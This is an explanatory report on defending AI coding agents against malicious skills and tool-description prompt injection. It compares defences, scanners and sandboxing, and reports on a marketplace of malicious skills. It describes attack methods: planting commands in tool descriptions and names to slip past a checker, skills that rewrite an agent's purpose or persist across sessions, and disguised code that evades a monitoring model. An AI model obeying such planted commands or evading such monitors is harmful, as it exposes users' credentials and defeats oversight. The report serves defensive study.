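A company can guard against such changes by pinning a skill, which means accepting only the exact version that someone has reviewed. Pinning would have kept out the code added to the copied skills until the next review, but it would not have stopped AIR, because the skill's own files never had to change. Pinning also works only if the agent's software checks the version properly. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw disclosed in September 2026 that affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub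 Copilot and Gemini CLI. All four requested the pinned version of a plugin but never verified that the code they received matched it.

### Defences that protect only some surfaces

A defence that works on tool outputs may do nothing for descriptions. Sakib and colleagues tested three defences on AgentDojo's banking tasks with three models. The last column of the table shows how many user tasks the agents completed when there was no attack:

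| Defence | Attacks through outputs | Attacks through descriptions | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Marking outside text (Spotlighting) | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Filtering tools by description | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

Repeating the user's request reminded the models of their task and prevented some attacks through tool outputs. There was no evidence that it protected them from commands in tool descriptions, where attacks rose slightly, though the rise could easily be chance. Sakib and colleagues explain that this defence and Spotlighting both act on text that arrives while the agent is working, and a tool description is already in the context by then.

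The filter inspects tool descriptions before the agent receives them and withholds some of the tools. It stopped every attack, but the agents completed fewer than half as many user tasks. Without a payment tool, for example, an agent can't send money to an attacker or pay the user's rent. The absence of successful attacks is therefore at least partly a result of the agents having fewer tools, not of better judgement.

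Unlike most of the 13 models in the main experiment, these three were much more vulnerable to injection through descriptions than through outputs. Repeating the request might be more useful for a model that is more vulnerable through outputs, such as GPT-4.1.

Another possible defence is to label each tool with how far the agent should trust it. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tried this with WebMCP, a draft standard that lets web pages offer tools to agents. The attacker in the study controlled one script on a page, such as an advertising component. The browser gave each script a credential for the tools it registered, and this credential helped decide each tool's trust label.

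The credentials stopped scripts from overwriting or removing one another's tools, attacks that had previously succeeded every time. But the labels didn't stop commands in descriptions, which succeeded in 71 of 80 attempts, compared with 69 of 80 without any defence. A malicious script that registers its own tool gets a valid credential just as a legitimate script does, and the credential shows who controls the tool, not whether its description is safe. Labels also did little against attacks through tool outputs, because the browser assigns a label before the tool has produced any output.

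Lee and colleagues then added a checker that read descriptions and outputs first and could not call tools. Commands in descriptions now failed in all 80 attempts, and commands in outputs succeeded in only 2 of 80. The checker used the same language model as the main agent, so the improvement can't be due to a more capable model. The result fits the evidence that models are better at recognising malicious skills when asked to look for them.

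A more determined attacker, who knew the checker's instructions and learned after each attempt whether it had worked, got 15 of 16 payloads through. It did this by moving the command from the description into the tool's name, usually in a single rewrite. The main agent could then call the tool before the check had finished, because the name suited the task. Lee and colleagues propose blocking all tool calls until the checker has approved every piece of metadata.

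They also found that removing a malicious tool may not remove its influence. In one test, a tool's output contained instructions for a bank transfer. Deleting the tool when the user moved to another page only reduced the attack's success rate from 80 to 70 percent, because the output was still in the conversation. A user who removes a malicious skill partway through a session may face the same problem, and would be safer starting a new session.

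### What malicious skills in circulation contain

How much this matters in practice depends on what attackers do. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, collected 703 malicious skills from the ClawHub marketplace. Of these, 86.3 percent claimed to need other software that the user or the agent had to install first, and that software was usually malware.

In the paper's detailed results, only 247 skills, or 35 percent, are attributed to the single cryptocurrency-theft campaign that its summary describes as dominating the sample. The sample is more uniform in other ways, since two accounts published 81 percent of the skills and 86.6 percent had the same basic aim of delivering malware.

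Only 12 skills, or 1.7 percent, mainly targeted the agent itself, such as its instructions, goals or how its sessions start. One told the agent to give a single fixed reply and explain nothing. Another rewrote the agent's stated purpose so that it would collect other agents' system prompts and spread the skill's message to them. A third installed a command that ran at the start of every later session, even if the user never opened the skill again.

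The researchers' sampling method probably exaggerates how uniform malicious skills are. They started with publicly reported skills, then looked for others by the same accounts, which favours prolific authors. Reviewers may also find malware more easily than a misleading sentence. VirusTotal has reported that some malicious skills hide their instructions from reviewers, so such attacks may be more common than the sample suggests.

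The attacks in Skill-Inject are quite different from those on ClawHub. Of the 76 that Schmotz and colleagues sort by type, only four deploy malware or ransomware, while 26 steal data and 19 bias or manipulate results. The Skill-Inject attacks also plant the command in an otherwise useful skill, whereas many of the skills on ClawHub were little more than a short description and a fake requirement. Clawsights, which collects a real credential as part of a plausible service, is closer to Skill-Inject's contextual injections.

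Benchmark success rates therefore don't show how often agents fall for the malicious skills now in circulation. In some of those cases the user installs the malware, and the agent's judgement plays no part. Benchmarks are more useful for showing what attackers could do if crude methods stopped working. Both collections provide little evidence about metadata, because Skill-Inject uses descriptions only to support commands in the body, and MalSkillBench has no separate category for payloads in descriptions.

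### Scanners and false alarms

To test scanners on a wider range of attacks, Guo, Jia and colleagues had a language model generate another 3,214 malicious skills. They ran each skill with an agent in an isolated environment to check that it worked as intended. But for attacks made only of instructions, they also kept a skill if the agent recognised the attack and refused, so some of these attacks may never have worked.

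Most scanners that did well on malicious code did worse on malicious instructions. The researchers also ran the scanners on 4,000 popular skills that they took to be harmless:

| Scanner | Malicious code caught | Malicious instructions caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 99.8% | 97.6% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 96.5% | 83.1% | 36.6% |
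| AI-Infra-Guard | 99.2% | 74.8% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, fixed rules only | 46.9% | 18.7% | 9.6% |

Sentry's scanner detected 97.6 percent of instruction attacks, which contradicts the researchers' summary that the strongest scanner collapses on them. Its main weakness is false alarms. The security company Snyk reported 76 malicious skills among 3,984 for ClawHub. If Sentry's scanner performed as it did in the study, it would flag about 75 of those malicious skills and more than 900 harmless ones.

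The choice of test skills can greatly change how good a scanner appears. VirusTotal's service caught 87.9 percent of the skills from ClawHub but only 21.6 percent of the whole benchmark. Most of the ClawHub skills delivered malware, and the service recognises known malware very well, but it caught only 9.1 percent of the ClawHub skills that stole credentials directly.

Two tests by the small firm Workloft, both using NVIDIA's scanner SkillSpector without its optional language model, show false alarms in daily use. Churchill (2026), in *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, found that nearly all of the 15 skills the scanner advised against installing were official plugins from the agent's maker.

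In the later test, Alfred and Bob (2026) scanned 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files (*Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*). They read all 276 serious warnings and found nothing malicious. Seven warnings were accurate, mostly about broad permissions or the handling of credentials. Many of the rest concerned documentation, or text that quoted an attack to warn the agent about it. The scanner caught 9 of 10 malicious skills that they planted, but if it had blocked items automatically, it would also have blocked 41 of the 107 harmless ones. They now treat a warning as a reason for a person to look at the item.

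### Limits on what the agent can do

Restricting an agent's access can stop an attack that neither the model nor a scanner recognised. Opus 4.7 ran the Clawsights skill without identifying the theft, but the skill would have had nothing to steal if the program had kept the GitHub token out of the agent's environment. Blocking connections to unknown addresses would have stopped the upload. Such limits also work against commands that run before the model reads the skill, provided the limits cover the whole program and not only the model's requests.

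A second model can judge each action instead, as in Claude Code's auto mode. This is more flexible than a fixed list of permissions, but attackers can mislead the second model too. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that disguises what a piece of code will do. Rehberger reports that it gets past auto mode about 80 percent of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

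Willison later added that this was not a typical prompt injection, because the model never followed a planted command. The attack is still relevant because a malicious skill could include misleading files. Willison agrees with Rehberger that unattended agents should run in a sandbox with limited network access, and that passwords, keys and personal folders should stay outside it.

### Judgement as one layer

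Those who rely on the model's judgement can reply that it doesn't have to stop every attack, because each one the agent declines is one fewer for the other defences to catch. Datadog Security Labs, which sells security products, writes: "Model-level defenses still matter, but they cannot be the only control."

Suppose 1,000 agents read a command to send a password to a stranger, and network limits stop 95 percent of such uploads. If every agent obeyed, 50 passwords would get out. If only 5 percent obeyed, two or three would be expected to get out. An attacker who raised the compliance rate to a third, as the trained attacker did against GPT-5.4, would get about 17.

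This calculation assumes that the two defences fail independently. That is plausible for a model and a network limit, but less so for two models that read the same text, because a payload that misleads one may mislead the other. Adding more scanners doesn't necessarily help. Guo, Jia and colleagues combined Sentry's scanner with tools designed for ordinary software packages and for prompt injection, and found no combination that gave a better overall balance between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms.

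The agent's judgement matters most when an attack needs no unusual access. A sandbox that lets an agent write programs will also let it write a biased one. GPT-5.4, for example, wrote a biased scholarship-selection program whenever Guo and colleagues planted the command to do so in a tool description. Network limits would not have helped, because the agent didn't need to send any data. In MalSkillBench, Sentry's scanner caught more than 91 percent of attacks that manipulate content, but AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's scanner caught only about a third. If a scanner misses such a command and the agent follows it, the remaining safeguard is a person who checks the finished program closely enough to notice the bias.
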